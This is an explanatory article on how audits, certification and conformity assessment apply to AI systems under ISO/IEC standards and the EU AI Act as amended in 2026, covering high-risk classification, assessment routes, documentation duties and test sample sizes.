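# Auditing and certifying AI systems: how conformity assessment works and how it applies to large technology firms

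## What audits, certificates and conformity assessments are

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements. Audits, laboratory tests, inspections and certificates are all forms of it, and all long predate artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires conformity assessment before certain AI systems can be put on the market, though a July 2026 amendment postponed that requirement. Large technology firms also undergo outside audits under other laws, and some buy certificates voluntarily.

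Such checks are needed because outsiders cannot see everything that matters about a system. For example, an employer considering software to rank job applicants can watch the vendor's demonstration and try the software on some old applications. But the employer will not learn from either what data the vendor trained the system on, how often it ranks good candidates low because their degrees are foreign, or whether anyone at the vendor would notice if an update made this worse. A regulator has the same problem with many vendors at once.

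The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics and companies, explains certification with the example of buying coffee from a stranger. The customer relies on food-safety training and on checks by other people. The group wanted a similar system for AI, but found little demand from buyers and therefore little investment. Its members included Ernst & Young and other firms that sell assurance, which had a financial interest in the group's conclusions.

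### The basic terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the vocabulary that assessors use. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000:2020, reconfirmed in 2025) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. An assessment can also show that the requirements are not fulfilled.

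*Testing* determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a web page for general readers, gives the example of a blood test. A laboratory that runs 10,000 past applications through the ranking software and reports the error rate for men and for women has also carried out a test. The result is a measurement, and deciding whether the error rate is low enough is a separate step.

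In an *inspection*, an inspector examines an object and decides whether it conforms to requirements. The inspector compares the object with the requirements if they are detailed, and uses professional judgement if they are general. For example, an expert might inspect the training data to decide whether it represents the likely applicants well enough.

An *audit* is a structured, documented examination of evidence against criteria stated before the audit begins. An auditor might ask the vendor for its written rule on retesting after updates, pick five updates, and check each one for test records.

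*Certification* follows this kind of work. A third party reviews the findings, decides that they demonstrate conformity, and issues a written attestation for a stated scope and period. A certificate might cover version 4 of the ranking software, used for office jobs, for three years. The issuer can suspend or withdraw it. When the vendor itself attests that its software conforms, the attestation is called a *declaration*. ISO/IEC note that neither a certificate nor a declaration is in itself a legal guarantee.

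In *accreditation*, a national body such as Germany's DAkkS attests that a certification company is competent and impartial in a particular kind of assessment. Accrediting the company does not involve examining the ranking software, so a vendor that calls its product "accredited" is misusing the word.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or something it provides. Testing by a vendor's own team is first-party. So is an internal audit by a consultant the vendor hires, because the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A report written by an outsider is therefore not necessarily a third-party report.

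In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as when an employer sends its own specialists to examine the vendor. ISO/IEC also includes regulators that enforce consumer-protection law in this group. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A body can have one without the other. For example, a certifier that nobody controls may still be reluctant to fail a good customer. The definition of a third party does not rule out payment by the firm under assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors all work at DAkkS, reports that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired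 and paid by the firms they assess.

### What a certificate covers

An assessment can cover almost anything, including data, a design, a claim, a person or a whole organisation. Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, match the parts of an AI system to suitable methods. Inspectors and laboratories can examine the dataset, the software and the hardware. For the model, Kuch and Kirmes add validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. For the organisation, they propose an audit of its management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to run its work. They propose product certification only for the complete system, with surveillance afterwards.

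A certificate for one of these objects is weak evidence about the others, so its scope is the first thing to read. A language model may do well in laboratory tests, but the vendor then adds instructions, a database and a user interface, and a recruiter uses the result for a kind of job that nobody tested. A firm with a certified management system (ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for AI) has shown that it can set up and run procedures for developing and monitoring AI. It can follow those procedures and still sell a biased product. A personal certificate shows that an engineer or auditor is qualified, but it doesn't cover what that person has built or checked.

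Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless give management systems a large role. In their view, assessors can examine a rule-based system directly with some certainty, but must assess a deep neural network indirectly, through the organisation that runs it and through monitoring, because its behaviour is hard to predict. They call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for such networks.

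That claim is too strong if taken literally, because a laboratory can measure the ranking software's error rate on a given set of applications even if no one understands its inner workings. Kuch and Kirmes themselves explain that there is no agreement on what to measure or what thresholds to set, such as how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or when a model counts as robust. Developers' own tests are not enough, because a certifier needs methods that give comparable results on many firms' systems.

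Experience with medical software supports a more modest version of their argument, that assessors should examine the process as well as the product. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes how assessors under the older medical-device directives expected software makers to submit their full quality assurance system. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the product alone gave too little assurance. Jacobs and colleagues, including Kuch and Kirmes, take the same position on AI in their later article.

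### The chain of trust

A buyer who relies on a certificate depends on several organisations and will never deal with most of them.

1. **Requirement.** Lawmakers, or the parties to a contract, state what must be true of the system, for example that it must be accurate enough for its purpose.
2. **Standard.** Technical committees turn the requirement into things that people can check, such as a metric, a test method or a set of records.
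3. **Assessed firm.** The firm builds its system or organises its work to meet the standard, and keeps the evidence.
4. **Assessing body.** A laboratory, inspector or certifier examines the evidence. It must itself follow standards on how to do so.
5. **Accreditation body.** This body checks the assessors' competence and impartiality, and works under a standard of its own, ISO/IEC 17011.
6. **Public authority.** The state gives the accreditation body its authority and enforces the law in the market.

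The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, or to use another state's if having its own would not make economic sense. These bodies are non-profit and do not compete for customers, unlike the certifiers they supervise. Kuch and Kirmes explain that members of the World Trade Organization can recognise the results of one another's accredited assessors, so a firm does not have to repeat the same costly assessment in every country.

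The arrangement does much more to ensure that assessors check well than to ensure that they check against good standards. A competent, impartial and accredited certifier will certify conformity to a weak standard if the scheme uses one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report places the main difficulty for AI at the top of the chain. Early AI management standards set out how a firm should make decisions but left open whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or profit. Its contributors argue that governments have to settle such aims because standards committees lack the legitimacy to do it, and that buyers will be unable to compare certificates until governments do.

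### The kinds of assessing body

Accreditation always covers a particular activity, and each activity has its own standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series. The table combines accounts by Kuch and Kirmes and by Jacobs and colleagues.

| Standard | Who works under it | What they can judge | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A dataset, model, piece of software or technical file | A management system |
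| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | How an organisation develops, monitors and corrects its AI systems | The technical system itself |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measurable characteristics, such as an error rate on a fixed dataset | The organisation's procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A complete AI system, by a combination of audit, inspection and tests | Anything beyond the certificate's scheme and scope |

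The European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for outside assessments under the AI Act's own procedure, because that procedure covers technical documentation as well as a quality management system. The recommendation is not legally binding. For certain other products, the association recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 with an added requirement that auditors know the product, which Jacobs and colleagues consider enough to make up for the difference between the two standards.

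Kuch and Kirmes conclude that AI needs certification schemes but no new standard at this level. A certification scheme is a set of rules specifying which requirements a certifier applies to a given kind of system and how the certifier checks them.

### The EU's framework for products

The AI Act takes its regulatory mechanisms from EU product law. In 2008 the EU adopted the New Legislative Framework, a common template for laws on goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Regulation 765/2008 provides for accreditation, and a companion decision supplies standard definitions, duties and assessment procedures. A 2019 regulation governs market surveillance, the policing of products already on sale.

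Under this template, the law contains only essential requirements, which describe the result a manufacturer must achieve. European standards organisations write the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

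The manufacturer must then demonstrate conformity by one of the procedures that the law for its product allows. Lawmakers choose these procedures from eight modules, lettered A to H, and their variants. In module A the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In module B a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state, examines the design or a specimen, and another module covers production. In module G the notified body verifies every product, and in module H it assesses the manufacturer's whole quality assurance system. Under Commission guidance, lawmakers should choose the least onerous modules that suit the product and its hazards.

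After a successful assessment, the manufacturer affixes the CE marking, the letters "CE", to the product or its papers. EU Monitor defines the marking as a manufacturer's indication that an item meets EU legal standards. Module A does not require anyone outside the company to examine the product before the marking is applied. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the marking does not protect the manufacturer against product-liability claims. Market surveillance authorities can investigate products that carry it.

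The EU adopted this framework for the AI Act mainly to avoid double work. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission observed that AI would become part of products that already had to pass an assessment. A separate AI procedure would have required a machine's maker to undergo two assessments for one product. Because the AI Act and most of the sectoral laws share a template, the maker can address the AI requirements within the assessment it already undergoes.

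Jacobs and colleagues think that lawmakers gave up too much for this convenience. Most of the sectoral laws predate the AI Act, and their procedures suit hazards that arise in physical production. A check that catches a badly made part may miss a system that grows more biased as its own outputs feed back into its data, and the procedures were not designed to address harm to fundamental rights. The objection is strongest where an assessor examines a product once and never looks at the organisation that made it.

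According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission has grouped reviews of the framework, market surveillance and standardisation under the name "European product act". In March 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament that it expected to adopt the legislative proposals in the third quarter of the year (European Parliament, 2026). New modules would change AI assessments only after lawmakers wrote them into each sector's law.

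### Roles and categories in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. In the recruitment example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety component counts as the provider of the AI system, even if another firm wrote the software.

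Conformity assessment is compulsory only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or because it is used in an area listed in Annex III, such as employment. Software that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Annex III. Article 43 determines whether the provider may carry out the assessment itself.

A *general-purpose AI model* can perform many distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. The vendor may well have built its ranking software on a language model from another company. The duty to assess conformity applies to the finished high-risk system, so it falls on the vendor, even if much of the software's behaviour depends on a model the vendor did not train.

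## How the EU AI Act decides which assessment a system needs

A provider first determines whether its system is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. If it is, the provider uses Article 43 to find the assessment procedure that applies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, changed both articles. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

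The duty to assess will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than the original Act provided, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a year later. A system that is on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. The exemption gives firms a reason to launch early, though it is less useful to a firm that keeps redesigning its products.

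Providers can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which contain many worked examples. The draft predates the enacted amendment and is out of date on machinery. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As far as public reports show, the guidelines were still a draft in early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it.

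### Safety components and regulated products

Article 6(1) concerns products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this article only if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires a third-party conformity assessment. If manufacturers may assess the product themselves, the AI system is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

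A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, as with a system that monitors gas concentrations and shuts equipment down. A component with some other purpose also qualifies if its failure may endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy, which qualifies if a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. AI that plans heating times around a household's habits does not qualify, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

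Lawmakers wanted the omnibus to narrow this definition because, according to a recital, the original wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The next paragraph, however, brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas example is classified as before. The narrowing is modest and mostly confirms how the Commission had already interpreted the old wording. Damage to property may be an exception, because the general definition includes it but the paragraph that brings systems back mentions only health and safety. Read literally, the new text no longer treats an optimiser that could ruin goods but not hurt anyone as a safety component.

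A change to the second condition may matter more to technology firms. An outside assessment no longer counts if the product needs it only because of other risks, such as radio interference. Manufacturers of wireless devices like phones and smart speakers, which fall under the Radio Equipment Directive, can assess electrical safety themselves. If they have not applied harmonised standards, they may need a notified body for other aspects, including use of the radio spectrum. A spectrum check alone can therefore no longer make an AI feature in a phone high-risk.

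Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. It was unclear whether such a law "requires" an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues noted that on a strict reading it does not, so the AI would not count as high-risk. They argued that it does, because Article 43(3) contains a rule for high-risk products with this option, and the rule would otherwise have no purpose. The Commission takes the same view in its draft, citing a recital in the 2025 toy safety regulation.

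The omnibus all but confirms that a product can be high-risk even when its manufacturer has the option to opt out of third-party assessment. Under the amended Article 43(3), high-risk status does not remove that option, which makes sense only if such products can be high-risk. An AI safety component in a toy can therefore be high-risk even though no notified body ever examines the toy. To use the option, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are missing) that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

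### Listed uses and the exemption

Article 6(2) covers AI systems intended for uses listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. For example, a system that scores individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, but one intended only to assess companies from their balance sheets is not. The Commission can add uses to the list or remove them, subject to conditions in the Act.

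A system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under a listed use. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation, and must determine whether the system falls under a listed use before putting it on the market. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission rejects the idea that providers can avoid those requirements by adding oversight. Dividing a product into parts does not change its class either, because the Commission would classify several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a listed use.

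Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. For example, software that only converts CVs to a common layout would probably qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health or behaviour.

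The provider applies the exemption to its own system. It must document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The omnibus kept the duty to register but cut the information a provider must enter.

### The routes under Article 43

Once a system is high-risk, its route depends mainly on the reason for that status.

| Why the system is high-risk | Procedure | Notified body |
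|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics, in all other cases | Annex VII | Compulsory |
| Any other listed use (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Annex VI, internal control | None |
| Product law in Section A of Annex I | The sector's own procedure, with AI Act checks added | Depends on the product law |
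| Product law in Section B of Annex I, such as those for vehicles and aircraft | Whatever the sector's law lays down | Depends on the product law |

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, while under Annex VII a notified body examines both. Providers of high-risk biometric systems may not have a real choice between the two procedures at first. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. If the rules applied today, these providers would almost certainly need a notified body because so few standards are available.

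Some systems fall under both annexes. Software that reads a patient's emotions to help diagnose depression is probably both an emotion-recognition system under Annex III and a medical device under Annex I. The omnibus added a rule that providers of such systems follow the procedure in the product law, which in this example is the one for medical devices.

That rule may have an effect that lawmakers are unlikely to have intended. It applies to any high-risk system that a Section A law covers, whether or not that law requires a notified body. For example, a wireless camera that identifies faces is arguably radio equipment. Its maker could argue that the radio procedure displaces the biometric one, and so might avoid the notified body that Article 43 would otherwise require. The wording allows this argument, though an authority could reply that the radio directive covers the camera but not the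 identification software.

### What the mapping of sector procedures found

The AI Act borrows procedures from other laws, so readers cannot tell from the Act alone how an assessor will examine AI in a given product. Jacobs and colleagues went through the laws in Section A and built a table showing which procedures, or combinations of procedures, a manufacturer may use for each product category.

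The choice of procedures varies widely between products, and each of the eight modules is available under at least one law in the table. The manufacturer of a personal watercraft can choose among eight procedures or combinations for its design and construction, while the maker of an ordinary class III medical device has two. Annex VII closely resembles module H1, in which a notified body assesses both the quality system and the design, but only the laws on lifts and cableways offer H1. Many products can instead go through modules such as B, C, F or G, which do not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system.

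This led to the team's main objection to the original Article 43(3). An assessor had to examine the AI system's technical documentation, but had to audit the quality management system only if the sector's law required it. The team wants both assessed in every case.

The Commission's 2025 omnibus proposal added the quality-system assessment but deleted the technical checks. Jacobs and colleagues replied that the procedure would then lack technical checks instead of a quality-system assessment. Under module H, which relies on quality assurance, a notified body could approve a firm without testing or inspecting its AI.

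The enacted text avoids both problems. Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of the quality management system and applies the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation and tests. It also applies the part on surveillance, so the notified body must return after giving its approval. The team's article appeared on 17 July 2026, nine days after the date of the amending regulation, but it deals with the earlier text and the proposal, so its criticism of Article 43(3) is largely out of date. It is still unclear how the Annex VII provisions on quality systems, which describe work by a notified body, apply to a manufacturer that has lawfully opted out of using one.

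The criticisms of Article 6 still apply, because high-risk status continues to depend on whether an older product law requires an outside assessor. If AI makes a formerly harmless product dangerous, the product's law may still allow self-assessment, and the high-risk requirements then don't apply to the AI.

Custom-made medical devices are the clearest example Jacobs and colleagues give. Medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess devices in the higher risk classes, but it exempts custom-made devices other than class III implants. AI that serves as a safety component in an exempt device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if an error could kill the patient. The maker avoids both the notified body and all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The team calls for an urgent correction, which the omnibus did not make.

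The gap is probably narrow, because medical-device law defines a custom-made device as one made to a written prescription for a particular patient. A firm therefore cannot use the exception by adapting its standard software to a hospital. The gap could matter more if developers begin to build diagnostic or treatment software for individual patients, a possibility the authors raise.

The sector procedures may change again. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be limited. It must not lower the overall level of protection.

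### Machinery

The omnibus treats machinery differently from the other products that Jacobs and colleagues mapped. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already listed the laws on vehicles and aviation. An AI safety component in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act's requirements and assessment rules no longer apply to it directly.

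The Commission must write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation itself. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Machine makers will then deal with one law, but its strictness depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

Machinery law already has one provision aimed at AI, which requires an outside assessment for machinery and components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Jacobs and colleagues welcomed this as a partial remedy for the weakness in Article 6, but pointed out that most other product laws have no similar provision and that this one covers only self-evolving systems.

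### One firm, five systems

Suppose a large technology firm sells five AI systems and is the provider of each. One is the CV-ranking software from the earlier example. The second is a face-identification service that finds people in camera footage by comparing their faces with a database, for a purpose the Act does not prohibit. The third is a face login that unlocks a customer's account. The fourth is diagnostic software that marks possible tumours on scans, and the fifth is a general assistant that answers questions and drafts text.

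| System | High-risk? | Route | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Internal control | Recruitment is a listed use, and the tool profiles applicants |
| Remote face identification | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Notified body, unless the firm fully applies standards or common specifications and chooses internal control | Remote biometric identification is a listed use |
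| One-to-one face login | No | None | Annex III excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity |
| Diagnostic software | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | Medical-device procedure with a notified body, plus the AI Act checks | The software is itself a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| General assistant | Depends on how the firm presents it | None if it is not high-risk, otherwise usually internal control | The intended purpose may include listed uses |

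The CV-ranking tool is clearly high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the high-risk systems. The exemption for tools that only prepare a human decision does not apply, because the tool evaluates people from their personal data, which counts as profiling and rules out the exemption.

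The two face systems may fall into different classes even if they share much of their software. The login compares one face with the stored image of the person the user claims to be. The identification service searches for a match among many people, possibly without their knowledge. If the firm later used the login camera to infer customers' emotions, that function would itself be a listed use. The Commission's AI Office may also take charge of a large firm's outside assessment, for instance if the service runs on a general-purpose model that the firm developed itself.

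The assessment of the diagnostic software depends first on its class under medical-device law. Software that informs diagnostic decisions belongs in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as a missed tumour could. The firm would then choose either an assessment of its quality system and technical documentation or an examination of the product type combined with checks that products conform to it. Under either option, the notified body must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

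The assistant is the hardest to classify. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the firm's advertisements show the assistant screening job applicants. The European Commission wants any limits stated "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials.

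This reading would make many general assistants high-risk, and it is open to challenge. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and has a separate category for foreseeable misuse outside that purpose. The draft includes this distinction but counts foreseeable uses as intended if the provider did not exclude them. The Commission's best argument is that a firm that advertises its assistant for every kind of work has specified a very wide purpose. If that purpose extended to biometric uses such as emotion recognition, internal control might not be enough.

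The firm can avoid the problem by consistently excluding the listed uses. If an employer then adapts the assistant to rank applicants, the employer changes the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then assess the system, even though it did not build it and may not understand it well. The original firm would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it clearly specified that the assistant was not to be changed into a high-risk system.

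### The dispute over self-assessment

The CV-ranking tool could affect the careers of millions of people, but no outsider has to examine it before it goes on sale. The provider decides whether the tool is high-risk, whether the exemption applies, and whether the tool meets the requirements. An authority may check any of these decisions later. If the provider wrongly decides that the tool is not high-risk, the tool may not appear in the EU database, and the authority would have to learn of it another way.

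Jacobs and colleagues also criticize Annex VI itself, which the omnibus left unchanged. Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, including the arrangements for monitoring after sale, and provides for no surveillance of whether the firm follows them. The provider must still monitor its product, but nobody outside the firm routinely checks that it does. Under Annex VII, a notified body carries out this surveillance.

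Defenders of the arrangement can argue that it is proportionate, the same principle behind the Commission's advice to choose the least onerous suitable procedure. A firm using internal control must meet the same requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight as one assessed by an outside body, and is liable to the same penalties. An outside assessment adds fees and delay for every provider, including small firms and careful ones.

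Lawmakers also gave a more practical defence in recital 125 of the AI Act. Existing certifiers know product safety, but harms such as unfair rejection from a job are of a different kind. Requiring outside assessment in all eight areas would have placed a large demand on assessors with little relevant experience, who might have issued certificates of little value. Lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment for an initial phase.

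This is a good reason to start slowly, but it does not explain why the conditions for self-assessment are so loose. In some sectors, including toys, manufacturers may assess certain products themselves only if they apply harmonised standards. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission defends that condition as a way to prevent reliance on internal control alone where the public needs additional safeguards. The AI Act imposes a similar condition on biometric systems, but not on systems that rank job applicants, grade students or assess claims for public benefits. Providers of those systems may use internal control even if no harmonised standard exists, in which case they have to decide for themselves what counts as accurate or fair enough. Proportionality seems to allow an intermediate rule, under which these providers could assess themselves if they applied the standards and would otherwise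 need a notified body. This rule would work only once the standards were available.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other listed uses without a new act, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. This power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Since the Annex III rules begin only in December 2027, the Commission will have at most 20 months of experience with internal control before the first period ends.

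## What happens in an assessment and after a system changes

Under every Article 43 procedure, the assessor examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system. The provider must prepare both before the assessment begins.

### What the provider must document

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The table applies them to the CV-ranking software from the earlier example.

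| Article | What the provider must do | Evidence the vendor might keep |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test against thresholds set beforehand | A list of ways the ranking could harm applicants, with a test for each |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | The origin of the past applications, and who labelled them as successful |
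| 11, technical documentation | Write the file before sale and keep it up to date | The file described below |
| 12, logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically | A record of each ranking and the software version that produced it |
| 13, information for deployers | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | A warning that the vendor never tested the tool on senior posts |
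| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | A screen on which a recruiter can reorder the shortlist |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and maintain it | Test results, including attempts to fool the tool with hidden text in a CV |

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation under nine points. The first is a general description, including the system's purpose and version. The second and longest covers development: the main design choices, the origin and labelling of the data, any pre-trained models from other firms, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. Point 2(f) also requires a description of any changes the provider has already planned, which can spare the provider a new assessment when it makes them. The other points include the system's accuracy for particular groups of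 people, the reasons for choosing its performance metrics, the standards applied and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Article 17 lists 13 elements of an organisation's quality management system, including procedures for testing, data management, incident reports and modifications, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. One quality management system can cover many AI systems, but each AI system needs its own technical documentation. Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may submit a simplified version of this documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Large technology firms must supply the full version.

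### Annex VI: the provider's own check

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It also examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, turns these steps into instructions. The provider should gather its documents, check that they cover every requirement, and then assess each requirement. It can assess some by reading the documents, but needs to test the system for others. It should record how it assessed each requirement and assign the third step to qualified staff who know the system.

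Annex VI itself is less demanding. It does not require new tests, or that the people who check the system be separate from those who built it, so a developer could approve their own test report. AESIA tells providers that the assessment counts as carried out and passed once they have completed the three steps, but that can be true only if the provider finds that the system complies.

### Annex VII: assessment by a notified body

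A provider that uses a notified body first applies to have its quality management system assessed. The application lists every AI system under that quality management system and includes the technical documentation for each. The provider must also declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and use whichever approves first.

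The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later wants to change that system or the list of AI systems it covers, the provider must tell the notified body, which decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

A second application covers the technical documentation of the particular AI system, which the notified body examines first. Where relevant and necessary, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly remotely. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

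The notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the model's internal numbers), only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and made a reasoned request. An assessor of the face-identification service would therefore normally see the training photographs before the parameters, and might never see the parameters.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which states any conditions for its validity. If not, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. AESIA adds that a rejected provider must change the system or the documentation before resubmitting.

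No one knows yet how long an assessment will take for AI systems. AESIA reports that medical devices in Spain take an average of roughly 6 to 12 months from application to approval, and that recent cases have taken up to 18. A firm that releases a new version every week would release 26 to 78 versions in 6 to 18 months.

After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider to make sure that it follows its quality management system. The body can enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its AI, and retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits. Medical-device assessors visit yearly, make some unannounced visits, and review certification every five years.

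### Declaration, marking and certificate

Under either annex, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. It then affixes the CE marking. For a purely digital system, the marking can appear in the interface or behind a machine-readable code, as long as users can reach it easily. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE marking.

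Article 49 requires providers of most systems with uses listed in Annex III to register them in the EU database before putting them on the market. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and much of the information on police and migration systems goes into a section closed to the public.

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a system listed in Annex III and five years for AI in Annex I products. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. Internal control produces no certificate that could expire, so the vendor of the CV-ranking software doesn't have to repeat the assessment unless it substantially modifies the software. It must still keep its declaration up to date.

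### How many tests a claim requires

Suppose the provider of the face-identification service claims a false-match rate below 1 in 10,000, meaning that fewer than 1 in 10,000 comparisons between photographs of two different people wrongly produce a match. A notified body tests the claim and observes no false matches. How many comparisons must it have made to support the claim?

Let *p* be the true error rate. The chance that one comparison produces no error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent comparisons produce none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which an error-free run would still happen 5% of the time:

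(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 comparisons without an error. After 10,000 error-free comparisons, the true rate could still plausibly be three times what the provider claims.

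If the system makes one error, the tester needs about 47,000 comparisons to support the same claim, and if it makes two, about 63,000. A good system can fail the error-free test by bad luck. One with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as the claim, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 30,000 comparisons. Even a system ten times as good as the claim fails about a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, a provider needs either a system much better than it claims or a much larger test.

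These numbers apply to each population group separately. If a group accounts for 1% of 30,000 comparisons, the tester has only 300 for that group, and an error-free result supports an upper bound on the error rate of only 1 in 100. To support the original claim for each of ten groups, the tester needs about 300,000 comparisons. It also needs to know who belongs to which group, which may mean processing data on ethnicity or health. The omnibus text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

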